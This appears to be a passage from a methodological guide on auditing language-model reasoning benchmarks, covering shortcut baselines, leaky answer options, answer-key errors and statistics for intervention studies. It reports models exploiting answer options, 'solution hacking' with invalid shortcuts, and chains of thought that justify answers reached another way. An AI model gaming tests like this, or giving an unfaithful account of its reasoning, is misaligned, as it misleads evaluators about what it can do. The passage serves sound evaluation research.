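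Grouping can change the result. On VSI-Bench, the random forest of Brown and colleagues scored 43.0 with random folds, but 38.8 with all questions about one scene in the same fold. A baseline that used only answer frequencies for each question type scored 34.0, so grouping removed nearly half of the forest's advantage. On CV-Bench, which uses still images, grouping made almost no difference (56.1 against 55.7).

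An audit needs the rule's score on both random folds and folds grouped by template, as Brown and colleagues recommend. Grouping by template hides the leak when a template itself gives away the answer, but a model trained on the generator's output may have seen every template. Random folds estimate how much such a model could gain, while grouped folds estimate how much of that gain would remain with unfamiliar templates.

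Information about the correct answers can also leak into the features. The average size of refrigerators in the training folds is a fair feature, but an average that includes the refrigerator in the test question is not. Brown and colleagues suggest shuffling the answers in the held-out fold and confirming that no feature changes. The model's settings should also be chosen without using the held-out answers. *PetriBench* fitted a separate linear model to each question type and chose the settings by a second round of cross-validation inside the training folds.

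### Word counts on nineteen benchmarks

*Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans* (Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues, 2024) is the broadest application of word-sequence classifiers to language-model benchmarks. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioners' body language. The researchers took 19 multiple-choice benchmarks covering logic, causal and spatial reasoning, law and moral judgment, including the generated tests CLadder and ProntoQA. They extracted single words and pairs of adjacent words from each problem and represented them in twelve ways, such as how often each occurs or whether it occurs at all. A thirteenth set of features measured readability and variety of vocabulary. They trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on each set, chose the best version on one part of the data and scored it on another.

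Because the benchmarks have different numbers of answers, Pacchiardi and colleagues report Cohen's kappa instead of accuracy:

κ = (*P*<sub>o</sub> − *P*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *P*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *P*<sub>o</sub> is the classifier's accuracy and *P*<sub>e</sub> is the accuracy expected from random guessing. Kappa is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. On a test with two equally common answers, a kappa of 0.2 corresponds to 60% accuracy and a kappa of 0.6 to 80%.

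The classifier's kappa was above 0.2 on nine of the 19 benchmarks, and above 0.6 on a legal task about corporate lobbying and the spatial reasoning test SpaceNLI. Language models' scores were distributed similarly whether the classifier did well or badly, so the predictable benchmarks were not simply the easy ones.

Pacchiardi and colleagues then asked whether language models do better on the problems the classifier gets right. They had results for 44 models from 11 developers, though not for every model on every benchmark. For models from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral AI and Writer, they found moderate evidence of a small advantage (adjusted *p*-values below 0.1). For most of the other developers, they had only two models and five benchmarks, too few to detect an effect of this size. They call the evidence inconclusive, partly because the problems the classifier gets right may also be easier for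 a model that reasons. So the study gives good evidence that several benchmarks contain shortcuts, but much weaker evidence that the models used them.

### Where the rule and the model disagree

Gururangan and colleagues had used the same kind of split in 2018. They called the SNLI problems that their hypothesis-only classifier got right "Easy" and the rest "Hard", and tested three leading models on both. The best model scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the Easy problems and 72.7% on the Hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that such models rely heavily on artifacts. The 21-point gap is consistent with this conclusion, but a model that always gave the classifier's answers would have scored zero on the Hard problems, so the 72.7% is also evidence that the model was using more than the classifier's clues.

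McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, obtained a much clearer result by choosing the shortcut in advance. One of the three shortcuts they suspected models of using was the rule that a premise implies any hypothesis made up of its words. The rule correctly predicts that "The tall pilot thanked the teacher" implies "The pilot thanked the teacher", but wrongly predicts that "The pilot thanked the teacher" implies "The teacher thanked the pilot". In the training set of MNLI, a successor to SNLI, 2,158 examples supported the rule and only 261 contradicted it, so training did little to discourage it. McCoy and colleagues therefore used templates to generate HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs in which the suspected rules are right half the time.

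Four models trained on MNLI were almost always right where the rules gave the correct answer. Where the rules failed, the models' accuracy was mostly below 10%, although guessing would have given 50%. Even BERT, the strongest of the four, scored 0% on sentences that swapped subject and object. Scores this far below chance are hard to explain by difficulty alone, because a confused model would be right about half the time. Adding similar examples to the training data reduced these errors, so the failure did not show that the models were unable to learn the distinction.

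An evaluator can apply the same idea to any generated test with a known shortcut. Suppose a test has 1,000 two-choice problems like the one about Max, except that the correct candidate tends to appear less often in the rules than the wrong one. The correct candidate has the lower count in 640 problems and the higher count in 160, and the counts are equal in 200. Picking the candidate with the lower count, and guessing on ties, gets the 640 right and about half of the 200, so the shortcut baseline is 74%, with a 95% interval of about 71% to 77%. Two models each score 90%.

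| | Rule is right (640) | Rule is wrong (160) | Tie (200) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting rule | 640 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 100 (50%) | 740 (74%) |
| Model A | 627 (98%) | 96 (60%) | 177 (88.5%) | 900 (90%) |
| Model B | 576 (90%) | 144 (90%) | 180 (90%) | 900 (90%) |

Both models beat the baseline by 16 points, but only Model A's accuracy depends on the count. The total score is little evidence of this difference, because a score of 90% is compatible with any accuracy on the conflict subset from 37.5% to 100%. A model that got all 840 other problems right would need only 60 of the 160 conflict problems to reach 900. The total also depends on the mix of problems the generator produces. If the rule were right on 400 problems and wrong on 400, Model A would score about 81%, while Model B would still score 90%.

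Model A seems to rely on the count even for some problems whose chains it could have followed. If it counted only when it could not finish the chain, it would have to guess on ties whenever it got stuck. Its score of 88.5% on ties would then mean that it solved 77% of them and guessed half of the other 23% correctly. It should also solve about 77% of the conflict subset, but it scores 60% there, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 68%. The conflict problems may instead be harder in some other way, which the evaluator can look into by comparing the lengths of the chains in the three groups. Generating 1,000 conflict problems instead of 160 would narrow the interval from about 8 points either way to 3.

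Splitting the problems by a classifier's mistakes, as Gururangan and colleagues and Pacchiardi and colleagues did, makes a model's reliance on the count harder to see. A classifier that had learned the counting rule would miss the 160 conflict problems, but also about 100 of the ties, where the count gives no clue and it guessed wrong. Model A would score about 71% on this mixture, which makes its reliance on the count look weaker than it is. When the evaluator knows the feature, it is better to split by the feature itself.

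Even a rough comparison of which items a model and a simple rule each get right can keep an auditor from wrongly concluding that the model relies on the rule's clues. Xu and Gao compared GPT-4.1 with a classifier on 163 failed agent runs. The classifier read only one step at a time, so it could not check a step against the rest of the run. Each was right on 82 runs (50.3%), so the totals alone might have suggested that GPT-4.1 was picking up the same surface clues. But both were right on only 36 runs. GPT-4.1 was right on 44% of the runs the classifier got right and 57% of the runs it got wrong. If GPT-4.1 had relied on the classifier's clues, it would have done better on the runs the classifier got right.

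### What strong and weak baselines leave open

Some models do not use even a very strong shortcut, as Xu and Gao found with 311 runs of an agent that plays text games. The test's makers had inserted an error into each run, and in all but one run, the step with the error was the last one with written reasoning. The rule "name the last step with reasoning" was therefore right in 99.7% of runs. GPT-4.1 scored only 58.8%, which already suggests that it was not following the rule. The conflict subset contained only one run, so it was of no use here.

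Xu and Gao instead added plausible reasoning to the later steps, so that the rule pointed to the wrong place. GPT-4.1 lost 4 points and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 9. Four models that Xu and Gao had trained on the test's own labels lost between 31 and 99 points, after scoring between 99.7% and 100% on the original test. All of these models could have used the shortcut, but only the ones trained on the test depended on it. Srikanth and Rudinger similarly asked in 2022 whether language inference models that see both sentences ignore the premise, and proposed checking with altered examples, according to *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023).

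A baseline's low score rules out only the features and models that the evaluator tried. Feng and colleagues demonstrate this with a dataset in which a code word in the premise and another in the hypothesis together determine the answer. For example, A with B means that the hypothesis follows, and A with F means that it contradicts the premise. Neither word is informative alone, so a model that sees only one sentence does no better than chance, but a model that sees both can score 100% without understanding either. They found a milder version of the problem in SNLI. Their hypothesis-only model scored 70.1%, and giving it just the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%. With that noun, the model solved 15% of the problems that would otherwise have counted as hard.

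The same thing happened with CLadder. It was among the least predictable benchmarks in the study by Pacchiardi and colleagues, but *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* (Clarke, Karn and colleagues, 2026) later reported that a random forest on surface features reached 87%. The weak baseline on *PetriBench* likewise rules out shortcuts based on linear combinations of simple counts, but not shortcuts based on how particular places connect.

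A high score next to a weak baseline is not suspicious in itself. On one task in *Multi-Legal-Bench*, the text scan found no clues, but the models scored well, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.96. They may have had the skill being tested or used a clue that the scan could not detect. An evaluator who reports a weak baseline should therefore list the features, type of model and amount of training data behind it, so that others can see which shortcuts remain untested.

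## Checking the answer options and the scoring

The way a program generates wrong options for a multiple-choice question can reveal the right answer. After measuring what the problem itself leaks, an evaluator checks whether the options alone give the answer away. The evaluator then checks the scoring, because a model can reach the right answer by an invalid method, and a faulty answer key can mark a right answer wrong.

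### Wrong options that point to the right one

RAVEN is a widely used collection of generated picture puzzles. Each puzzle shows a three-by-three grid with the last picture missing, and the solver picks one of eight options to complete the pattern. The generator made each wrong option plausible by changing one attribute of the right answer, such as its shape, size or colour.

A smaller version with three attributes and four options shows what goes wrong. Suppose the right answer is a large black triangle.

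| Option | Shape | Size | Colour | Attributes shared with the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (right) | triangle | large | black | 2 + 2 + 2 = 6 |
| B | square | large | black | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| C | triangle | small | black | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |
| D | triangle | large | white | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 |

Three of the four options are triangles, three are large and three are black. Anyone who picks the most common value of each attribute gets the large black triangle without looking at the puzzle.

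Exam writers call this flaw *convergence*. *Writing Assessment Questions*, from Washington University in St. Louis, lists it among the flaws that help "testwise" examinees. NCCPA (2021), which certifies physician assistants in the United States, warns that examinees can guess an answer just from the terms the options repeat.

In *Stratified Rule-Aware Network for Abstract Visual Reasoning*, Hu and colleagues found that neural networks trained on RAVEN's options alone scored far above the 12.5% expected from guessing. They built I-RAVEN, which keeps the puzzles but replaces the wrong options. Its generator changes one attribute of the right answer to get a second option, changes another attribute in both to get four, and changes a third in all four to get eight. In the example, the options would be all eight combinations of triangle or square, large or small, and black or white. Each option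 would have a total of nine attribute matches with the other seven, so the vote would be a tie. On I-RAVEN, networks that saw only the options did about as well as guessing.

When the options are balanced, a model that works out only the shape can discard half of the eight options and score 25% by guessing among the rest. One that works out both shape and size can score 50%, so a score of 50% could come from a model that never solves a whole puzzle.

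### Answers with and without the options in view

Even balanced options can help a model that works backward from them. Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, measured how much 27 language models gained from seeing the options on 15 benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge. Their main comparison used three conditions:

- The model sees only the question and writes its own answer.
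- The model sees the question and the options together, reasons, and then chooses.
- The model reasons about the question alone, then sees the options and has to choose without further reasoning.

Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 percentage points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they wrote their own answers.

Lucky guesses account for part of this gap. A model that can solve a share *A* of the questions unaided, and guesses among *k* options on the rest, would score

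*A* + (1 − *A*)/*k*

Raman and colleagues count as *exploitation* only the gain from answer options that guessing can't explain. If a model scored 55% without options and 90% with four options, guessing on the questions it missed would raise the 55% to about 66%, and exploitation would be the remaining 24 points. Near misses also explain some of the gain. In about 23% of the cases where a reasoning model was right with the options and wrong without them, it had picked the option closest to its own answer.

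Strict marking may also have widened the gap. The program that marked the written answers rounded the key to the number of decimals the model gave, so if the key was 3.14, it would mark 3.1416 wrong. This problem doesn't arise when models reason first and then choose an option. Among the models that Raman and colleagues could test this way, all but one still did better when they could see the options while reasoning, even after an adjustment for what each could score from the options alone. So the options help, but by less than the 30 to 40 points suggest.

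With the question hidden, the best model, Qwen3-32B, scored 13 points above guessing. Some models scored below guessing, usually on tests that originally had no answer options and had them generated later. Scores below guessing also indicate a leak, since a model trained on such a test could learn to avoid the options that attracted the other models.

Raman and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to replace an option with a statement that no other option was correct, which was true in a quarter of the four-option questions. Without the question, reasoning models' lead over other models shrank from 12.6 points to 5.3. But the reasoning models picked the new option 56% of the time, apparently because they treated the task as a trick. The other remedy was to use more wrong options and harder ones. Reasoning models still gained more from the ten options per question in MMLU-Pro than other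 models gained from the four in MMLU. *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters*, in the version presented at the ICML conference in 2026, also reports that the wrong option a model chooses often gives a misleading picture of the mistake it made.

### When success without the question is a skill

*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2026) disputes the view that answering without the question is always a flaw. The researchers gave 12 models the answer options from three knowledge tests without the questions. All scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC, a test of school science. To find out how the models did this, the researchers classified 180 written explanations from three of them.

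Some explanations relied on shallow cues, such as choosing 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled facts about the options, ruled out false statements or worked out what the question must have been. When a model tried to reconstruct an ARC question, its reconstruction matched the real question in meaning 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Balepur and colleagues point out that these strategies use the knowledge that the questions are meant to test, or additional skills.

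The researchers suggest reading the explanations to decide which questions to repair. In one question, the options for best demonstrating a reaction that gives off heat were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Gemini 2.5 Pro, shown only the options, chose the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. After the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model chose the glass bottle.

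This defence works for questions about the real world. But on a generated test with nonsense nouns, a model can't reconstruct the question from options like "blick" and "kiv", so an options-only score well above chance means the options are faulty. It doesn't show that a particular model used the flaw when it also had the question.

### Right answers by invalid methods

Removing the options doesn't guarantee that a right answer came from the intended method. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, studied solutions to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems in which a model replaced the essential step with a shortcut. They call this *solution hacking*, and identify it with three questions:

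1. Does the shortcut replace an essential step that the problem is meant to test?
2. Does it bypass the skill, or exercise it in an unexpected but acceptable way?
3. Does the reasoning establish the answer, or only show that the answer fits some of the conditions?

Experts with doctorates applied these criteria to 300 solutions. Ren and colleagues then used the experts' labels to develop an automatic judge, a majority vote of three language models that are given the problem and the solution but not the answer key. The judge flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of solutions to competition problems, and 37.4% of solutions to problems from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. The solutions to the harder problems included some from weaker models, which took shortcuts more often. For the strongest model of each family alone, the rates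 were 2.2%, 16.1% and 26.3%.

These are shares of all solutions, right or wrong. Among right answers to the harder problems, the judges flagged between 8.2% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 44.1% (GPT-4.1). Leaving out flagged answers can change a ranking. GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 48.1% against 46.9% for Kimi K3, but Kimi K3 had more unflagged right answers, 41.7% against 38.0%. Gemini's figure is less comparable because Gemini was one of the three judges and no model judged its own work, so a flag on a Gemini solution required both other judges to agree.

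The judge is too unreliable to settle individual cases. On the solutions the experts had labelled, it missed 40 of 103 invalid ones and wrongly flagged 32 of 190 valid ones, so about a third of its flags were wrong. The overall rates are more likely to be too low than too high. When Ren and colleagues corrected for the known errors of an earlier version of the judge, the estimates for the three strongest models rose in every subject.

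They also told three models not to take shortcuts and allowed them to decline a problem they could not solve rigorously. The table shows the results, in percent, on 1,008 solutions to hard problems.

| Instruction | Right | Right and not flagged | All flagged | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instruction | 41.5 | 34.7 | 22.3 | 0.0 |
| Avoid a list of shortcuts | 38.3 | 34.8 | 10.5 | 13.2 |
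| Show that the answer is necessary | 37.6 | 34.1 | 9.6 | 16.5 |
| Follow a stated grading rule | 39.8 | 35.1 | 12.6 | 13.1 |
| Plan the derivation in advance | 33.3 | 31.3 | 6.9 | 22.5 |

Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell by 8.2 points, but the share of unflagged right answers fell by only 3.4. Ren and colleagues infer that the models mostly could not have derived the answers they lost. That is plausible for the hardest problems, but the models also lost some sound solutions when they were allowed to decline. In physics, where few right answers had been flagged before, the share of unflagged right answers fell from 26.7% to 20.9%. On competition mathematics, it rose from 51.9% to 56.2% when models had to show that the answer was necessary, so the models could derive some answers they had previously reached by shortcuts.

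### Guess-and-check

Trying out candidate answers can be legitimate, and Ren and colleagues accept it where it is a standard method and the check is conclusive. They contrast two solutions to chemistry problems. In one, the solver derives an equation from the data, tries iron, and uses the equation to exclude the other metals. In the other, the solver recalls thallium sulfate, confirms that it contains 81% metal, and never examines any other salt.

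Ren and colleagues' main mathematical example is harder to criticise. The problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to give it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested nearby odd numbers for primality, and multiplied sequences of primes until one gave the right product. Ren and colleagues call this a hack because the search replaced the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one prime factorisation, so a match proves that the answer is right, even though the solution may be poor evidence of the intended skill.

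The same distinction applies to generated tests. In the problem about Max, a solver could work backward through the rules from each candidate. Tracing "blick" back to "wug" proves that Max is a blick, even if the solver tried "blick" first on a hunch, but picking "blick" because it occurs most often does not. A route through a graph is correct if every link exists, however the solver found it. To avoid rejecting valid solutions, an evaluator should decide which methods count, and whether a successful check rules out every other answer, before reading any solutions.

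A problem with a valid solution may still need fewer steps than its label implies. Juran, Kachler and Sileo (2026), in *Certify What You Plant*, examined generators that build a problem around a proof of a chosen length. They counted the steps that occur in every possible proof. ProofWriter problems labelled five steps deep had an average of 4.7 such steps. Problems with the same label in FLD×2, another generated collection, had an average of only 2.1, and their smallest proofs averaged 3.1 steps.

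Avoiding a particular step doesn't always make a solution shorter. Given A, "if A then B" and "if B then C", a solver can reach C by applying the rules in turn or by merging them first, and both routes take two steps. Juran and colleagues examined cells in ZebraLogic, a collection of grid puzzles, and found that 71% had no step that every route required, though the different routes to a cell nearly always used the same clues. A right answer in one cell is therefore weak evidence that the model worked through the whole puzzle.

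### Written reasoning as evidence

Judging a model's method from its chain of thought assumes that the text reflects how the model reached its answer, but sometimes it cannot. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a solution that sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get −827, and on the next line gives the correct answer, 73.

Other mismatches are harder to spot. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models 7,400 pairs of questions, such as whether one place is larger than another and the same question with the places swapped. By their criteria, models kept giving the same answer to both versions in 3% to 20% of pairs, depending on the model, with a plausible argument each time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, gave different release dates for the same film, which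 let it answer yes to both versions. Arcuschin and colleagues believe that the models often settled on an answer and then justified it, but acknowledge that the wording may instead have changed which facts the models recalled. Many of the pairs were also ambiguous. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the rates may not hold for current ones.

A solution can contain an error and still give a valid argument for its answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 solutions that had the right answer but contained a mistake. In eight, the mistake was in a line of thought that the model abandoned or corrected. In seven, it was in a side remark, and in another seven, it was a slip in calculation that did not affect the conclusion. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for the answer. Checking each step for errors is therefore a poor way to find invalid methods. When Ren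 and colleagues tried it, the step checker flagged 53% of the valid solutions.

Language models also grade solutions with flawed reasoning too leniently when the final answer is right. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* reports that some frontier models scored as low as 48% when grading such solutions, although they could solve the same problems almost perfectly. They often worked out the answer themselves and checked that the solution's answer matched.

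Scoring by the final answer can also make a model look worse than it is. In *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers*, models applied logical operators with unfamiliar names in chains of up to ten steps. In all 31 of Claude Sonnet 4's errors at seven steps, the written reasoning was correct but the declared answer was wrong.

A chain of thought can suggest which shortcut to test. If several explanations mention the length of an option, for example, the evaluator can equalise the lengths and see whether the score drops. That result would hold whether or not the explanations were faithful.

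### Checking the answer key

These checks all assume that the answer key is right. For a generated test, an evaluator can write a second solver that shares no code with the generator and run it on every instance. The solver should test the wrong options as well as the right one. Suppose the generator had added "Every wug is a zun" to the problem about Max. Since every zun is a kiv, both candidates would then follow. The stored answer, "blick", would still be correct, so a solver that checked only that answer would miss the fault. An instance is equally useless if neither candidate follows.

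Juran and colleagues derived the answers to all 11,376 true-or-false questions they took from ProofWriter and found no mismatch with the answer key. They also found none among 455 problems from FLD×2. If a random sample of *n* instances contains no errors, the error rate of the whole set is probably below about 3/*n*, which is 0.7% for the FLD×2 problems. An evaluator who wants to rule out an error rate above 1% needs to check about 300 randomly chosen instances and find no errors.

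Hand-written tests can have far more errors. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists examined six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 errors they classified, 194 were in the question or the answer key, 95 were in the marking, and only 19 were the model's. In one case, the marking program gave no credit for *P*/(3√6) because the key listed the equivalent √6*P*/18. In another, the question left out a convention that changes the answer by a factor of four.

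The corrected scores depend on which questions the physicists chose to check. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. The physicists reviewed only questions that the model failed on every attempt, and they excluded 86 of the 202 questions as defective. Removing 86 questions on which a model scores zero would by itself raise 47.3% to about 82%, so the new score depends on whether those exclusions were correct. Reviewing only failures also misses questions where the model gave the same wrong answer as the key. The result on CMT-Benchmark, a test of condensed-matter theory, is stronger evidence because the physicists reviewed all 50 questions. They repaired 29 and excluded one, and the model's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2%.

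If strong models disagree with the answer key, that is a good reason to check the question, but it doesn't prove the key is wrong. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) describes a hand check of three suspect questions from GPQA, a graduate-level science test. Independent evidence supported an error in the key for one question, another was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. An evaluator should therefore review the questions where models disagree with the key as well as a random sample, but estimate the error rate from the random sample alone.

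For part of that sample, someone should solve the problems from the text the model sees, without using the generator's internal representation. A second solver that reads the internal representation would not detect that a template had turned "every dax is a fep" into "every fep is a dax". Tests built from older ones need the same check. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found errors from GSM8K and MMLU-Pro in later benchmarks, sometimes copied into many generated variants. A defective question can also make a model look dishonest. About 3% of the problems that Ren and colleagues gave their experts had a wrong key or no solution, and on two of these the judge mistook a model's struggle with an impossible problem for a shortcut.

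## Changing the problem and predicting what the score should do

After measuring shortcut baselines and checking conflict subsets, an evaluator can deliberately alter the problems. Before running such an *intervention*, the evaluator writes down the scores that the intended method and each suspected shortcut would get on the altered problems. Without written predictions, it is easy to explain any result afterwards.

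### Four changes and their predictions

Suppose every problem in a test resembles the one about Max. In each, a chain of rules leads to the correct candidate, which also appears more often than the wrong one. The evaluator suspects that a model either counts words or remembers the published problems. The table gives the predicted accuracy of three idealised models that each score 100% on the original test.

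| Change | Follows the chain | Picks the more frequent candidate | Remembers the published answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete "Max is a wug" | 50% | 100% | about 100% |
| Rename every noun | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Change "Max is a wug" to "Max is a zun", so that the answer becomes "kiv" | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Swap the candidates' counts and keep the chain | 100% | 0% | about 100% |

The counting model passes the renaming test, so a stable score under renaming is no evidence against counting. Swapping the counts detects a model that counts but not one that relies on memory. The predictions can also allow for real models, which may mix methods. For example, a model that follows the chain on 70% of the problems and counts on the rest would score 100% before the swap and 70% after it.

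Removing needed information is the hardest of the four changes to interpret. As with options-only scores, a score that stays high shows that the remaining text gives clues to the answer. It doesn't show that the model ignored the fact about Max when that fact was included. The prediction of 50% may also be too low. In the problem about Max, four nouns lead to "blick" and only one leads to "kiv", so a solver that understands the rules would guess "blick" without knowing what Max is. The audit of CLadder uses removals and word deletions, and its results are interpreted with these limits.

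Renaming has to be one-to-one, so that the new answer is the old answer renamed. *A2RBench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) replaces the symbols in generated abstract puzzles this way to measure how far models rely on familiar ones. A change that doesn't affect the logic can still make a problem harder to read. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, OpenAI's o1 picked the correct negation of a deeply nested formula 75% of the time when the formula used single letters and 62% when it used random 20-character strings. Models tended to abbreviate the strings and make copying errors. An auditor who had predicted "no change" might have mistaken the drop in accuracy for reliance on familiar names.

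A changed answer is most informative when the new problem is easier than the old one. "Max is a zun" needs one step where "Max is a wug" needed three, so greater difficulty cannot explain a drop in score. Reversing a shortcut feature in matched pairs, as the ProsQA audit does with each candidate's number of links, keeps the chain the same length, but the editing itself might still confuse a model. A control version with the same number of edits but the original link counts would show how much of the drop comes from the editing.

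### New names and new numbers

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues ran the best-known interventions on a reasoning test in *GSM-Symbolic* (2025, first released in 2024). They turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates in which names and numbers could vary, and generated 50 versions of each, or 5,000 questions. The solution steps stayed the same, so they expected a model that reasons to do equally well on every version. The table gives the scores, in percent, of four of their 25 models.

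| Model | Original questions | New names | New numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9b | 87.0 | 88.6 | 83.1 | 79.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0 | 89.1 | 84.9 | 82.1 |
| Mathstral-7b | 80.0 | 81.0 | 77.3 | 74.0 |
| Llama3-8b | 74.0 | 75.6 | 75.5 | 74.6 |

Changing only the names did not lower these models' scores, but changing the numbers lowered three of the models' scores by a few points. GPT-4o, the strongest conventional model at the time, scored 95.0% on the original questions and 94.9% with both changes. Mirzadeh and colleagues interpreted the drops as a sign that models imitate solution steps from their training data, and hypothesised that current models were incapable of genuine logical reasoning.

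Larger numbers are another possible explanation. In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site, Ivanova and colleagues (2025) pointed out that the paper's example template could not have produced the original question it was based on, because that question has 62 toys in total and the template draws the total from 100 to 500. They measured how often Phi-3.5-mini makes mistakes in addition and estimated that the larger numbers in this template would lower its score by 4.5 points even if its reasoning were perfect. Its score on the whole benchmark fell by 5.9 points, but an estimate from one template is little evidence about the other 99.

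In a later revision of the preprint *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues report that arithmetic accuracy hardly fell. Of the equations Gemma2-9b wrote in its solutions, 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new versions. With four equations per question, this difference would raise the share of solutions containing a wrong equation by about 2.3 percentage points, roughly a third of the 7.9 points that Gemma2-9b lost. Arithmetic errors therefore seem to explain some of the drop, but not most of it.

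### Whether a fall is larger than chance

Mirzadeh and colleagues compared each model's 50 scores on the new versions with its single score on the originals and found significant differences for most models. Their test treats the original score as exact, although it comes from only 100 questions. Ivanova and colleagues accounted for the uncertainty in the original score and found no significant difference for 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, three did worse on the new versions and one did better.

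The published figures allow a rough check of whether a model's score on the original questions is unusual. If the originals were just one more set of versions, that score would lie within two standard deviations of the average of the 50 sets about 95% of the time. Gemma2-9b's score is outside that range, at 2.6 standard deviations above the average, while Phi-3.5-mini's is within it, at 1.7 above.

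A better analysis uses the fact that each altered problem has a partner. Suppose a model answers 1,000 problems and an altered copy of each:

| | Altered copy right | Altered copy wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 880 | 50 |
| Original wrong | 20 | 50 |

The score falls from 93% to 90%. *McNemar's test* ignores the 930 pairs with the same result both times and looks only at the 50 losses and 20 gains. If the change had no effect, a loss and a gain would be equally likely. With *b* losses and *c* gains, the test computes

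(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*)

which here is 900/70, or about 12.9. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time. When there are few losses and gains, the evaluator should calculate the exact probability instead, as for coin flips.

Pairing also narrows the interval around the fall. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends it for comparing two models on the same questions, and the formula works equally well for one model on two versions:

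SE = √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>² − 2 SE<sub>A</sub> SE<sub>B</sub> *r*)

SE<sub>A</sub> and SE<sub>B</sub> are the standard errors of the two scores, and *r* is the correlation between them across questions. In the example, *r* is about 0.56, and the 95% interval for the fall is 3.0 points plus or minus 1.6. Treating the two versions as unrelated samples would give plus or minus 2.4.

Both calculations assume that the 1,000 pairs are independent. Suppose instead that they come from 100 templates with ten number-swapped copies each. A model that misreads one template will probably fail on most of its copies. In the worst case, the 50 losses are all ten copies of five templates, and the 20 gains are all ten copies of two others. The split is then five templates to two, and a split at least that uneven happens by chance about 45% of the time. The interval widens from 1.6 points either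 way to about 5.2, so it includes zero.

For *m* copies per template, the number of independent pairs to which the data are equivalent is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

where *n* is the total number of pairs and ρ is the correlation between copies in whether the change helps or hurts. If ρ is 0.3, the 1,000 pairs are worth about 270. Generating more copies of the same templates soon stops helping, and the evaluator needs new templates.

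The evaluator can use a *clustered bootstrap* to get an interval without estimating ρ. The evaluator draws 100 templates at random from the 100, with repeats allowed, keeps all ten pairs of each template together, and recalculates the fall. After a couple of thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, applied this kind of analysis to GSM-Symbolic. They ran 20 of the original open models again and fitted

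log-odds of a right answer = baseline + template effect + effect of the new version

so that easy and hard templates each had their own starting point. They resampled templates 2,000 times. The new versions made a significant difference for eight models, before any correction for testing 20. The numbers in the new questions were also larger than in the originals, and once the researchers took the size of the numbers into account, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight.

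Długosz and colleagues also changed how the models had to answer. For Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, the effect disappeared when it wrote a program to do the calculation, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic. Gemma2-9b and Mathstral-7b had trouble only with the original prompt and were largely unaffected by larger numbers. The researchers found no explanation for this other than patterns learned in training. So the same intervention lowered scores for different reasons in different models.

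Mirzadeh and colleagues accept in their revision that their results are not significant under the assumptions of Ivanova and colleagues, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone either understands a question and answers every renamed version correctly, or does not understand it and fails them all, so any variation between versions is a sign of weak reasoning. They are right that results for each question are more informative than totals. But their argument does not allow for occasional slips, and the results of a model that reasons well but slips 3% of the time would also vary between versions.

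A model using the intended method should score the same after three of the four interventions, but a non-significant difference doesn't establish that the score stayed the same. The evaluator should decide beforehand how large a fall would matter, then check that the whole confidence interval for the fall is below that size. If the intervention changes the result on 5% of pairs, a confidence interval of plus or minus two percentage points requires about 480 independent pairs.

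An audit that tries four changes on five models makes 20 comparisons, and on average one of them will look significant at the 5% level by luck. Researchers can correct for this. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, reanalysed a ranking of nine models on MMLU, correcting for all 36 possible pairs, and found that three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant.

### A clause that should not matter

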